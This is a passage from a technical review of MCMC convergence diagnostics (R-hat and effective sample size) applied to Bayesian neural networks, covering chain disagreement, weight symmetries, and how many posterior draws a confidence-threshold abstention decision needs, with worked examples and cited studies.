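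*DESI Strong Lens Foundry V* (2025), another study of gravitational lenses, includes an appendix on the problem because an earlier paper from the project had reported TensorFlow's values without taking the root. The mistake was harmless, since values that pass a limit of 1.1 without the root also pass with it. The extra term in Brooks and Gelman's formula, $B/(MN)$, is small only when the chains agree, because $B$ grows with $N$ when they don't. The appendix describes it as a small correction simply because $MN$ is large. For the two chains with means 0 and 1, the extra term is 0.25, and Brooks and Gelman's ratio is 1.75, compared with 1.22 for the textbook's R-hat.

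The ratio without a root also appears outside TensorFlow. *Sampling parameters of ordinary differential equations with Langevin dynamics that satisfy constraints* (2024) defines a version without the root for several parameters at once. A developer writes in *R hat with only one chain*, a thread on Stan's user forum, that Stan's interfaces compute different versions of R-hat and that nobody is making it a priority to align them.

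R-hat limits also still vary. *GIGA-Lens 2.0* still uses 1.1. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) uses 1.05 and also requires at least 100 effective draws per chain. By the approximate link between R-hat and ESS, the 1.05 limit alone would guarantee only about 10 effective draws per chain, so the ESS requirement is much stricter. A reported R-hat is hard to interpret without knowing the formula, the number of chains and whether the chains were split.

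### One value for each quantity

Strictly, a statement that a chain has converged, or that it has an ESS of 500, should name the quantity it refers to, though researchers often leave this out. Stan's *Notation for samples, chains, and draws*, part of an older manual, describes convergence as a property that holds for all functions of the parameters at once, but says that R-hat may not work equally well for all of them. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, write that different quantities computed from one chain can settle at different times.

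Suppose one chain is stuck around $-3$ and another around $+3$, each with variance 1 and the same symmetrical shape. For $\theta$, the variance between the means is 18, and R-hat is $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4. For $\theta^2$, the two chains have identical distributions, and R-hat is close to 1. If the application uses only $\theta^2$, the failure to mix does not harm the average. Conversely, chains with nearly equal means may differ in how often $\theta$ exceeds some high value.

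Vats and Knudson's link between R-hat and ESS holds only if both refer to the same quantity. A user estimating the average of a function $g(\theta)$ has to apply the function to every draw and compute both diagnostics on the results. In a sampled classifier, the function is the predicted probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ of a label for one input. Each input-label pair has its own R-hat and ESS, separate from those of the weights, so a test set of 10,000 images with ten possible labels has 100,000 values of each diagnostic.

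## What the diagnostics show when applied to neural networks

For most statistical models, users compute R-hat and ESS on the parameters. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, and many different sets of weights produce the same predictions, so chains can differ in every weight without any practical consequence. Researchers who sample networks have therefore started to apply the diagnostics to the predictions, but they disagree about how to interpret the results.

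### Interchangeable hidden units

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = v_1\tanh(u_1 x) + v_2\tanh(u_2 x)$$

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from $-1$ to 1. Suppose chain A stays near $u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = 3$, $v_1 = 2$, $v_2 = -1$, and chain B has the same two units in the opposite order. Both chains then predict about $2\tanh(x) - \tanh(3x)$ at every input. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 within its chain, long chains give these values:

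| Quantity | Mean in chain A | Mean in chain B | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| $u_2$ | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| $v_1$ | 2 | −1 | 21 |
| $v_2$ | −1 | 2 | 21 |
| Prediction at $x = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Reversing the signs of both weights of a tanh unit also leaves its contribution unchanged. Two hidden units therefore have $2! \times 2^2 = 8$ equivalent arrangements, and a layer of 16 has about $10^{18}$. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, cite an estimate that even small networks easily have more than $10^{200}$ equivalent arrangements.

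Under the usual Gaussian prior, all the copies have the same posterior density, because they have the same prior density and fit the data equally well. Equal prior and posterior densities do not imply the same function, although Sommer and colleagues state that they do. They require only an equal overall fit to the training data, and two networks that fit equally well can still disagree about a scan from an unfamiliar camera. A sampler can therefore stay in one of several identical copies without affecting its predictions, but missing a different solution changes them.

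Even a perfect sampler would give useless averages for the weights of a tanh network. It would visit each set of weights and its sign-reversed copy equally often, so every weight would average zero.

Good R-hat values for the weights don't guarantee that the chains' predictions agree either. Take a single unit, $v\tanh(ux)$. One chain alternates between $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and another between $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. In both chains, each weight is $1$ in half the samples and $-1$ in the other half, so R-hat is about 1 for both weights. Yet one chain always predicts $\tanh(x)$ and the other always predicts $-\tanh(x)$. Real chains would seldom jump like this, but R-hat computed one weight at a time ignores how the weights combine.

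### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image and text classifiers

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for both the weights and the predictions in their HMC study. For images, they trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 available images so that each of their 512 processors had an equal share. They also left out two common techniques: batch normalisation, because it makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, and random alteration of the training images, because it leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning.

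They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. They set the length of each HMC path so that successive draws would be independent if the posterior were a Gaussian as wide as the prior. Each draw took 70,248 steps and about an hour of computing. Including the discarded draws, the three chains needed over 60 million passes through the data, and each chain would have run for about 12 days. In a second experiment, they used a network with more weights to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and kept 400 draws from each of three chains.

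About 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set and about 98% on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions in weight space.

Most weights looked fine despite the symmetry, likely because the data hardly constrain them. In the study, the posterior standard deviation of most weights was close to that of the prior. If two units both have weights that range over nearly the whole prior, swapping the units makes little difference to the distributions of their weights.

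#### The R-hat limit in the study

The study's R-hat limit of 1.1 has to be converted before it can be compared with other work, because the study used TensorFlow Probability's version, which omits the square root and includes Brooks and Gelman's extra term. With three chains of 240 draws, the limit corresponds to about 1.04 on the textbook scale, which is stricter than the usual 1.1 but looser than the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. This version also doesn't split the chains or rank-normalise and fold the draws, so it could have missed a drift shared by all the chains or a chain that was too narrow. By the approximate link between R-hat and ESS, a prediction right at the limit has about 13 effective draws per chain, or 40 in total.

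Three chains also give a very noisy estimate of the variance between chains. If the chain means are roughly Gaussian, three perfectly mixed chains with 31 effective draws each would exceed the limit by chance for about 9% of predictions, so the 9% that failed on CIFAR-10 do not prove poor mixing. But if the chains settle around different means, and the variance of those means is a fifth of the variance within a chain, about a third of such predictions would still pass. The published shares are good evidence that the chains do not grossly disagree, but they are weak evidence about any single image.

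It is also unclear how many images the failures affected, because the 91% counts each of the ten labels separately. The failing 9% could belong to as few as 9% of the images or as many as 90%. Most labels are implausible for any given image, and an abstention rule based on the top averaged probability needs the R-hat of that probability, which the pooled figure does not give.

#### Other evidence of mixing

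The study has other evidence that a single chain explored a wide range of predictions. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one. For some test images, a single chain moved back and forth between near certainty in the right label and near certainty in a wrong one. In a plot of the posterior density on a plane through three draws from the same chain, the draws appeared to lie in three separate modes, so the chain must have travelled between them through other dimensions.

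A check on the discarded draws was also reassuring. On IMDB, accuracy showed no trend after the first few draws. On CIFAR-10, it rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 draws, where the authors set their cutoff. They conclude that HMC does not mix perfectly in weight space, but they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions. They accept that a large part of the posterior could lie in regions none of the chains reached.

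### Many chains on small regression networks

Sommer and colleagues used far smaller networks, so they could run many more experiments. They used fully connected networks of up to seven layers to predict quantities such as the strength of concrete and the energy needs of buildings. They sampled mostly with the No-U-Turn Sampler, using up to 12 chains. Each chain had 10,000 warm-up steps followed by 8,000 draws, or 4,000 on the two largest datasets.

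Many of the chains got stuck near their starting points and predicted worse than a linear model. In networks with three layers of 32 tanh units, only 31% of the chains beat the linear model on one dataset. Failures were far more common with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The failed chains were removed before the diagnostics were computed. Removing them makes sense for studying the remaining chains, but R-hat was designed to reveal this kind of failure, and identifying stuck chains by their errors requires labels.

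#### R-hat by layer

Among the remaining chains, R-hat for the weights fell in the later layers. The weights in those layers varied more within each chain, and R-hat divides by that variation, so it can fall even if the chains' means are no closer together. If the means of two chains differ by 1, R-hat is about 2.4 when the variance within each chain is 0.1, but only 1.02 when it is 10.

The authors suggest that the chains stay in separate modes in the first layer because it is connected directly to the inputs and so has little freedom. Units in the middle layers can exchange roles more easily. In a seven-layer network, the weights became less variable again in the output layer.

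A low R-hat fairly describes the middle layers, because chains that cover the same wide range overlap. But averaging R-hat over the whole network is misleading, because the many loosely determined weights can hide the disagreement between chains in the first layer. ESS was low for the weights throughout the network and followed no clear pattern across layers, and the paper judges it a poor measure of convergence in such networks.

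#### Disagreement in a calibrated model

The chains' predictions also disagreed, even though the pooled model was well calibrated. On a dataset of aerofoil noise, intervals from a few draws or a few chains were too narrow. With more of both, 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so these results do not show that the intervals would stay accurate after a shift.

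R-hat depends on the quantity it is computed from. Sommer and colleagues describe a pointwise version that draws one random outcome from each sampled network's predictive distribution. These outcomes include the noise in the data, which increases the variance within chains and so lowers R-hat. For example, if two chains have average predictions of 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 within each chain, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, R-hat is 3.7 for the predictions but only 1.2 for the random outcomes. Izmailov and colleagues avoided this by computing R-hat from the predicted probabilities.

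Other researchers compute R-hat on a single measure of performance over the test set. For the regression networks, R-hat was fairly close to 1.1 when computed on the typical size of the error, but often considerably higher when computed on the likelihood of the true values. The likelihood also depends on how uncertain each network is, and the chains differed in that too. Either measure can miss a disagreement between chains, since two chains may make equally large errors on different inputs.

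#### Diagnostics for one chain at a time

Sommer and colleagues expect different chains to reach different solutions, so they propose checking each chain separately. Their chain-wise R-hat applies split R-hat to a single chain, usually divided into four pieces instead of two. In models that performed well, the values for the weights were close to 1.1 or lower. The test can detect that a chain is still drifting, but a chain that has never left a poor region can pass it. A limit of 1.1 is also lenient. Based on the link between R-hat and ESS, four pieces that just meet it may contain only about 19 effective draws in total.

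The other proposal is to track the cumulative log predictive density. After each new draw, the user averages the chain's predictions so far and computes the log density that this average assigns to the true values in a held-out set. A curve that levels off suggests that more draws will add little. A curve far below those of the other chains suggests a bad chain, which the user can stop early and replace. However, the thousandth draw has only a thousandth of the weight in the average, so the curve tends to flatten even if the chain is still moving. The method also requires labels, which a system does not have for the inputs it receives in use.

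To remedy stuck chains, the authors start each one from a separately trained network, an approach that Sommer and Rügamer still favoured in 2026. With ReLU networks and only 100 steps of warm-up, the average error was below the linear model's on all six datasets, except on the concrete data with 100 draws, where it was 0.70 against the linear model's 0.63. However, because all the chains now start from solutions that the same training procedure found, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between chains that started from widely scattered points.

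### Symmetry under a newer prior

A more informative prior does not necessarily remove the problem. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) proposes a prior that gives each hidden unit a budget of variance and divides it unevenly among the unit's incoming weights, with the aim of producing a sparse network, in which most weights are close to zero. The paper uses networks with one layer of 16 hidden units and samples their weights with four chains of 1,000 draws. Because the prior treats all hidden units alike, swapping two of them still leaves the posterior density unchanged, and R-hat for a single weight is as hard to interpret as before. The paper also notes that multiple modes and unidentifiable weights make convergence difficult.

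The symmetry matters for one of their experiments, in which they remove small weights and measure the loss in accuracy. In one version they choose which weights to remove separately for each draw, so the order of the units is irrelevant. In the other they average the absolute size of each weight over all draws and remove the same weights from every draw. If the order of the units differs between chains, this average combines weights that have different functions. In the network with two hidden units, the incoming weights of 1 and 3 would both average 2.

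On a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, removing the same weights from every draw quickly ruined the predictions under the regularised horseshoe, an established sparse prior. One of the new priors preserved accuracy over a much wider range of pruning levels. Arnstad and colleagues point out that using a single pattern for all draws prunes more aggressively than choosing one for each draw. The damage may also have been worse because the network's units can be in a different order in each draw, so the same position can hold unrelated weights. This would affect weights from an irrelevant input less, because they should be small for every unit.

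Arnstad and colleagues also plot the effective number of non-zero parameters for every draw. This is a single number for all the incoming weights, and it does not change when units swap places. They use it to measure complexity, but R-hat would also have a clear meaning for it, because chains in different copies should give it the same distribution.

### Two interpretations of disagreement between chains

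In the standard theory, every chain should eventually sample the same posterior, so lasting disagreement between chains means the sampler has failed to mix. Izmailov and colleagues follow this reasoning when they apply R-hat to predictions and treat values near 1 as a success. Sommer and colleagues argue that a diagnostic for predictions should not penalise differences between chains, because visiting different modes is essential to good sampling. They see these differences as part of the uncertainty the user wants to measure.

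The experimental results are compatible, because chains may mix well in one setting and badly in another. One study used long HMC paths on classifiers and compared three chains using a fairly loose limit. The other used small regression networks whose first-layer weights were in separate modes.

The two sides also agree that the posterior should include every solution that fits the data. What separate chains cannot supply is the right proportion of each. If chains never leave the mode where they settle, the pooled average gives every chain equal weight, however much posterior probability its mode has. Suppose the posterior for an eye scan has two modes. Networks in mode A give disease a probability of 95%, and those in mode B give it 5%. With four chains, the following can happen:

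| Share of the posterior in A and B | Chains in A and B | Exact probability of disease | Pooled probability | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | High |
| 90% and 10% | 2 and 2 | 0.86 | 0.50 | High |
| 50% and 50% | 4 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Near 1 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system would abstain needlessly in the 90% and 10% case. In the last case, it would answer with 95% confidence even though the exact posterior is evenly divided, and R-hat would give no warning. If each chain is equally likely to settle in either mode, all four end up in the same one an eighth of the time. More chains make this less likely, but the pooled average then weights the modes by how often chains reach them, which depends on how the user starts the chains.

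The disagreement between chains therefore reflects both a failure to mix and real uncertainty. Sommer and colleagues are right that discarding it would make the model overconfident. But good calibration on one test set does not show that the pooled chains represent the modes in the right proportions, especially for inputs on which the modes differ more than they did in the test set.

The usual confidence scores cannot tell uncertainty within chains from uncertainty between them. Write $\bar p_m$ for the average prediction of chain $m$, $p_{mn}$ for the prediction of its $n$th draw, and $\bar p$ for the average over all the chains. The mutual information from the pooled draws splits into two parts:

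$$I = \Big(H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[\bar p_m]\Big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\Big(H[\bar p_m] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H[p_{mn}]\Big)$$

The first bracket measures disagreement between the chains, and the rest measures the average disagreement within them. For the earlier scan from the new camera, three draws gave disease probabilities of 95%, 95% and 5%, and the mutual information was 0.65 bits. All 0.65 bits would be disagreement between chains if each value came from a separate chain that never moved, and disagreement within chains if every chain visited the three values equally often. The averaged probability is 65% in both cases, so an abstention rule would treat them alike. The average is much more trustworthy in the second case because it does not depend on where the chains started.

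### R-hat on a shifted input

Computing the predicted probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ doesn't require the true label, so a clinic could compute R-hat for a new scan from an unfamiliar machine as soon as the scan arrives. The system already runs every draw on the scan to make its prediction, so R-hat adds very little computation, provided the system records which chain each draw came from.

R-hat should not replace the confidence score, however. It measures disagreement between chains relative to the variation within them, and that ratio may have little to do with the chance of an error:

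| Predicted probability of disease | R-hat | Averaged probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains average 0.990 and 0.995, with a standard deviation of 0.001 | 3.7 | 0.99 | The disagreement is too small to affect the decision |
| Chains average 0.05 and 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 64 | 0.50 | The average depends on the number of chains in each mode |
| Every chain moves between 0.05 and 0.95 equally often | 1 | 0.50 | The chains agree that the label is uncertain |
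| Every chain stays near 0.99, but the patient is healthy | 1 | 0.99 | The chains agree on a wrong answer |

A high R-hat for a scan means that the pooled probability is an unreliable estimate of the posterior's prediction. It does not mean that the answer is wrong or that the scan comes from a new source, since some ordinary test images also had high values. A low value does not prove that the answer is right, either. The difference between the chains' average probabilities shows whether they disagree enough to matter. With only three or four chains, R-hat for a single scan is also very noisy, so a strict limit would raise many false alarms.

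Izmailov and colleagues and Sommer and colleagues report R-hat for ordinary held-out data, not for shifted inputs. Sommer and colleagues also leave open how well their method detects out-of-distribution inputs. But the HMC study includes two comparisons between chains that come close to a convergence check on shifted inputs.

One example is an artificial regression problem whose training inputs lie in three separate intervals. The authors plotted the predictions of two chains across the whole range, including the gaps. Both chains became more uncertain away from the data, and their predictions were almost identical. These results are encouraging, but the problem has only one input variable, and the network has the same design as the one that generated the data.

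The other comparison used CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at several intensities. One chain chose the same label as the other two combined on 94% of the clean images but only 86% of the corrupted ones. The average total variation distance between their predictions rose from 0.074 to 0.133. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between labels to make the two predictions equal. These changes don't show that the chains mixed worse on corrupted images, because if individual draws vary more there, each chain's average is also noisier, and R-hat might hardly change.

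Agreement between chains was also a poor guarantee of accuracy. HMC mislabelled about 29% of the corrupted images, but the chains disagreed on only 14%, so they must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 15%. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 4% for the clean images.

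## How many draws an abstention decision needs

Even when a sampler works well, an average over a limited number of draws can fall on the wrong side of the abstention threshold. Suppose a system answers when its top averaged probability is at least 0.75. For one eye scan, the average over an endless run of the sampler would be 0.80, so the system should answer. If individual draws have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 30 independent draws has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.037. The threshold is then 1.37 standard errors below the long-run average, and the system wrongly abstains about 9% of the time. A chain of 1,000 correlated draws can give a less precise average than 30 independent draws. If its effective sample size (ESS), the number of independent draws that would be equally precise, is only 20, the standard error is 0.045 and the system wrongly abstains about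 13% of the time.

### The growth in draws near the threshold

Write $p_q$ for the long-run average, $\tau$ for the threshold, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the draws and $\Phi$ for the cumulative Gaussian distribution. If the average is roughly Gaussian, then

$$P(\text{wrong side}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|p_q-\tau|\sqrt{\mathrm{ESS}}}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ESS} \approx \left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{p_q-\tau}\right)^2$$

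where $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error and 2.326 for a 1% chance. Halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the ESS required. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and a threshold of 0.75, the requirements are:

| Long-run confidence | ESS for a 5% chance of error | ESS for a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 44 | 87 |
| 0.77 | 271 | 542 |
| 0.76 | 1,083 | 2,165 |
| 0.755 | 4,329 | 8,660 |

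The chain in the example yields one effective draw for every 50 it makes, so at a confidence of 0.76 it would need about 54,000 draws to reach the 5% level.

The spread of the draws matters as much as the distance from their average to the threshold. For the earlier blurred scan, every draw gave disease a probability of 65%, so a single draw is enough to place it below 0.75. If two thirds of the draws for the scan from the new camera give 95% and the rest give 5%, the average is again 65%, but the standard deviation is 0.42, and reaching the 5% level requires an ESS of about 49. Inputs need more draws when the sampled networks disagree about them, as they often do for unfamiliar inputs.

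In *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk*, Gandy (2009) studied the same problem for p-values estimated by simulation. For any fixed number of simulations, some p-values are so close to the threshold that the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. His algorithm instead keeps simulating until the running count crosses a boundary, which limits the chance of error to a level chosen in advance. In one example, 1,000 simulations gave a p-value of 0.041, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With the chance of error limited to 0.1%, the algorithm needed 8,574 simulations to confirm that the p-value was below 0.05.

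Gandy also showed that no method with such a guarantee can avoid the inverse-square growth. If the p-values are spread smoothly across the threshold, the expected number of simulations, averaged over the p-values, is infinite. The same problem arises with a classifier's confidence scores, so a system that uses such a method needs a cap on the number of draws and a policy for inputs that reach it.

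Wrong decisions near the threshold are common but add little to the expected loss if the probabilities are accurate. By Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.75 is right when an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.25. Answering the scan with a confidence of 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.20, so wrongly abstaining on it adds 0.05. A 9% chance of doing so adds about 0.004 on average. With 30 draws, the average added loss is at most about 0.006 at any distance from the threshold.

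The stronger reason to care about these errors is that they can make decisions inconsistent. A system that makes fresh draws each time may answer on a scan once and abstain on the same scan later. Reusing a stored set of draws makes the decision repeatable, but an unlucky set can then cause the wrong decision on many similar scans.

### Confidence sequences

Most inputs are far from the threshold and need few draws, so checking the average as the draws arrive and stopping once the decision is clear would save computation. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because a 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true average at any one check, and over an endless run of checks it will almost certainly miss at some point. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that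 are valid at all times at once. With 95% probability, none of the intervals ever excludes the true average. *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (2016) applied this idea to Gandy's problem.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such a sequence from imaginary bets. To test whether the long-run average could be $m$, a bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on each draw $y_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1. After $t$ draws the bettor has

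$$K_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(y_i - m)\bigr)$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend on earlier draws but not on $y_i$. If the average is $m$, every bet is fair and the bettor's expected wealth stays at one. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. Once it reaches 20, the method excludes $m$ at the 95% level. The interval contains the values that remain. In practice, a second bettor wagers that the average is below $m$, and the method combines their winnings.

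With $m = 0.75$ and a stake of 1, a draw of 0.95 from the scan with a long-run confidence of 0.80 multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.2, and a draw of 0.55 multiplies it by 0.8. Wealth grows by roughly 3% per draw, so it takes somewhat more than 100 draws to reach 20. A fixed sample needs 44 draws for a 5% chance of error, but choosing 44 in advance requires knowing how far the confidence is from the threshold.

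A classifier needs bounds that hold for all its classes at once. The simplest way to get them is to divide the permitted error among the classes, but with 100 classes a bettor's wealth would have to reach 2,000 instead of 20 to exclude a value. In *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences*, Denoodt, Hess and colleagues (2026) average the bettors' wealth across classes instead. The exact region this produces is hard to compute, so they enclose it in a box with one interval per class. This box is never larger than the one from dividing the error.

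### Three stopping rules

Denoodt and Hess use this box to decide when to stop sampling. They also keep the tightest bounds seen so far and use the fact that the probabilities must sum to one. Let $L_c$ and $U_c$ be the current lower and upper bounds for class $c$, and $\alpha$ the permitted chance of error. They propose a separate rule for each use of the prediction:

| Aim | Sampling stops when | Guarantee, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ |
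|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely class | The leading class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound | If sampling stops, the named class has the highest long-run average |
| Estimate all the probabilities | Neither bound of any class is more than $\varepsilon$ from the current average | If sampling stops, every probability is within $\varepsilon$ of its long-run average |
| Compare the top probability with a threshold $q$ | Some $L_c$ reaches $q$, or every $U_c$ is below $q$ | If sampling stops, the comparison is correct |

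The threshold rule applies directly to abstention. When $q$ is above one half, at most one class can reach it, so the rule determines both whether to answer and which label to give. With a lower threshold, a class could reach it without being the most likely one, so the system would also need the class-selection rule.

The experiments cover only class selection, which can give a very different result from abstention. On the blurred scan, every draw gives disease a probability of 0.65, so the class-selection rule soon names disease, but an abstention rule with a threshold of 0.75 would withhold the answer.

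#### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Denoodt and Hess first simulated 500 inputs with three classes. About a third of them were near-ties, with long-run averages of 46%, 44% and 10%. The rule found the leading class every time, but about a fifth of the inputs reached the cap of 400 draws without a certified answer.

They then used 1,000 test images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with a Laplace approximation around an 18-layer network. They set $\alpha$ to 5% and the cap at 200 draws, and checked the rule at eight points between 16 and 200 draws. Their reference was the leading class in a separate average over 1,000 draws.

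The rule resolved 89.9% of the images and used 48.6 draws per image on average. All the resolved images agreed with the reference. For the others, the system returned the current leading class without a guarantee, which brought overall agreement to 99.8%. Half the images needed at most 24 draws, but the unresolved tenth used about 40% of all the computation. (The paper also gives an upper quartile of 183 draws, which is incompatible with an average of 48.6.)

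| Method | Agreement with the reference | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 30 draws | 98.4% | 0.125 s |
| 136 draws | 99.8% | 0.566 s |
| 200 draws | 99.8% | 0.813 s |
| Adaptive, 48.6 draws on average | 99.8% | 0.253 s |

The adaptive method's time includes 0.055 seconds for computing the bounds. The method is more than twice as fast as using the smallest fixed number of draws that gives the same agreement. But a fixed 30 draws takes half as long as the adaptive method and changes the label on only about 14 more images in 1,000, so the adaptive method's main benefit for choosing a label is its guarantee. A threshold decision may need far more draws, because many inputs with a clear leading class have a confidence close to the threshold.

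### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the long-run average under the Laplace approximation. The exact posterior may favour a different class, and the certified class may not be the true label. The trained network classifies about 79% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and a certified class can be one of its errors.

The 5% is also the chance, for each input, that the rule stops with a wrong class. It does not limit the share of wrong classes among the inputs the rule resolves, so if the rule seldom stops on a certain kind of input, more than 5% of its answers there could be wrong.

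Denoodt and Hess did not test shifted inputs. Their guarantee holds for any fixed input, so it would still hold under a shift, though the shift could raise the number of draws and the share of unresolved inputs. A shift could also lower both, because if all the sampled networks are confident of the same wrong label on a scan from a new machine, the draws hardly vary and the rule stops almost at once.

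### The need for independent draws

The bets are fair only if the expected value of the next draw equals the long-run average, whatever the earlier draws were. Both Denoodt et al. and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas state this condition. Independent draws from a Laplace approximation, a variational approximation or fresh dropout masks meet it, but successive draws from a Markov chain generally do not.

Suppose the long-run average for the new-camera scan is 0.65, but the chain stays for a long time among networks that give 0.95. A bettor who stakes 1 against the correct value of 0.65 gains 30% on every draw, and after 12 draws has more than 20 times the starting wealth. The method then excludes the correct value with a supposed 95% confidence. Even if the chain mixes, 1,000 draws with an ESS of 20 would give intervals about seven times too narrow, because the method treats the draws as independent.

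*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) allows each draw's expected value to depend on past draws, but the interval is then for the running average of those expected values. For the stuck chain, that average would be 0.95, not 0.65.

Some stopping rules are designed for Markov chains. Flegal and Gong (2013), in *Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations*, stop sampling when a confidence interval is narrow enough relative to the quantity's size or standard deviation. *Multivariate Output Analysis for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2015) does the same for several quantities at once. Both guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that the intervals approach their stated reliability as the required width shrinks to zero. At any practical width, the user therefore depends on the chain having mixed and on a good estimate of its correlations.

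Storing the chain's draws partly solves the problem. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derive bounds for the mean of a fixed list of numbers sampled in random order without replacement. A system with 1,000 stored networks could run them on a scan in a fresh random order and stop early, with a valid guarantee about the average over all 1,000. That would save computation, but the full average would still have the error of a chain with an ESS of 20.

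### The cost of forward passes

Denoodt and Hess timed each draw, including its forward pass through the network, at about 4 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, the 1,083 independent draws for a confidence of 0.76 would take over four seconds, and the 54,000 correlated draws would take more than three and a half minutes.

Running draws in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total work. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (Özdemir, Streit and colleagues, 2026) divides the draws among several GPUs, which also reduces the memory each one needs. In the paper's training experiments, run time stayed almost constant when draws and GPUs increased together. Sommer and Rügamer recommend keeping most draws on disk and later distilling them into a smaller, more informative set. They expect the best set to depend on its use, since an average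 prediction needs fewer draws than an accurate estimate of a rare outcome.

#### Propagating variance without sampling the weights

Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid repeated passes altogether. Their method, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), starts from a variational approximation in which every weight has its own Gaussian. It sends a mean and a variance through each layer in place of a single number. For one weight $w$ multiplied by an independent input $a$, with means $\mu$ and variances $v$, the output has

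$$\mu_{\text{out}} = \mu_w\mu_a, \qquad v_{\text{out}} = (v_w + \mu_w^2)\,v_a + v_w\,\mu_a^2$$

Non-linear units are harder to handle. If the input to a ReLU unit, which turns negative values into zero, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 0.40, but a network that uses only the mean weights would output 0. CVP uses the correct average at each such unit, while an earlier method called Streamlining uses the output at the mean. CVP also adds a new rule for normalisation layers, which rescale values, and corrects the variances with factors fitted on held-out data. Finally, it draws samples from the Gaussian over the final scores and averages their softmax probabilities, which takes little compute because the network doesn't run again.

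Wieczorek and colleagues compared the methods on six combinations of model and dataset, three of them for image classification and three for questions or statements about images. These are the averages:

| Method | Time, relative to one draw | Coverage at 0.5% selective risk | Coverage at 1% selective risk | Selective risk averaged over all coverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | About 1 | 14.6% | 25.9% | 6.39% |
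| 2 draws | 2 | 16.7% | 25.7% | 6.84% |
| 4 draws | 4 | 18.6% | 27.4% | 6.52% |
| Streamlining | 2–3 | 15.2% | 25.5% | 6.39% |
| CVP | 2–3 | 19.8% | 29.2% | 6.16% |

Averaged over all coverages, both two and four draws had a higher selective risk than the mean weights, which use no draws and so have no Monte Carlo error. CVP had the best average on all three measures, though its lead over four draws at 0.5% risk is small compared with the variation between training runs. On a task of judging whether a statement about two photographs is true, CVP's coverage at 0.5% risk was 14.6%, compared with 14.0% for four draws and 8.2% for Streamlining.

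The comparison stops at four draws, so it doesn't show how CVP would compare with the 30 or 50 draws a careful user might take. The coverage figures also come from thresholds chosen using the test labels, whereas a working system has to set its threshold beforehand.

CVP removes most of the Monte Carlo error but introduces an approximation error by treating the values within a layer as independent, and more computation cannot reduce that error. It also requires a Gaussian approximation of the weights, so it cannot summarise a set of HMC draws or a deep ensemble. Wieczorek and colleagues tested it with only one kind of variational training and left the detection of out-of-distribution inputs to future work.

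## What can be certified without a reference posterior

Sampling diagnostics can look good even when the estimated probability is badly wrong. Suppose the posterior over networks that classify eye scans has two modes, each with half of the probability. For one scan, networks in mode A give disease a probability of 0.95 and networks in mode B give it 0.15, so the exact answer is 0.55. A clinic runs four chains, initialized so that each has a 90% chance of landing in mode A. All four land there with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%. If none of them crosses to mode B, they average 0.95, with R-hat near 1 and a high ESS. With a threshold of 0.8, the system answers "disease", although it would abstain if it used the exact probability.

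Running more chains would solve only part of the problem. The clinic would need 29 chains for a 95% chance that at least one starts in mode B. A high R-hat would then indicate a problem, but the average over many such chains would approach 0.87, and the system would still answer instead of abstaining.

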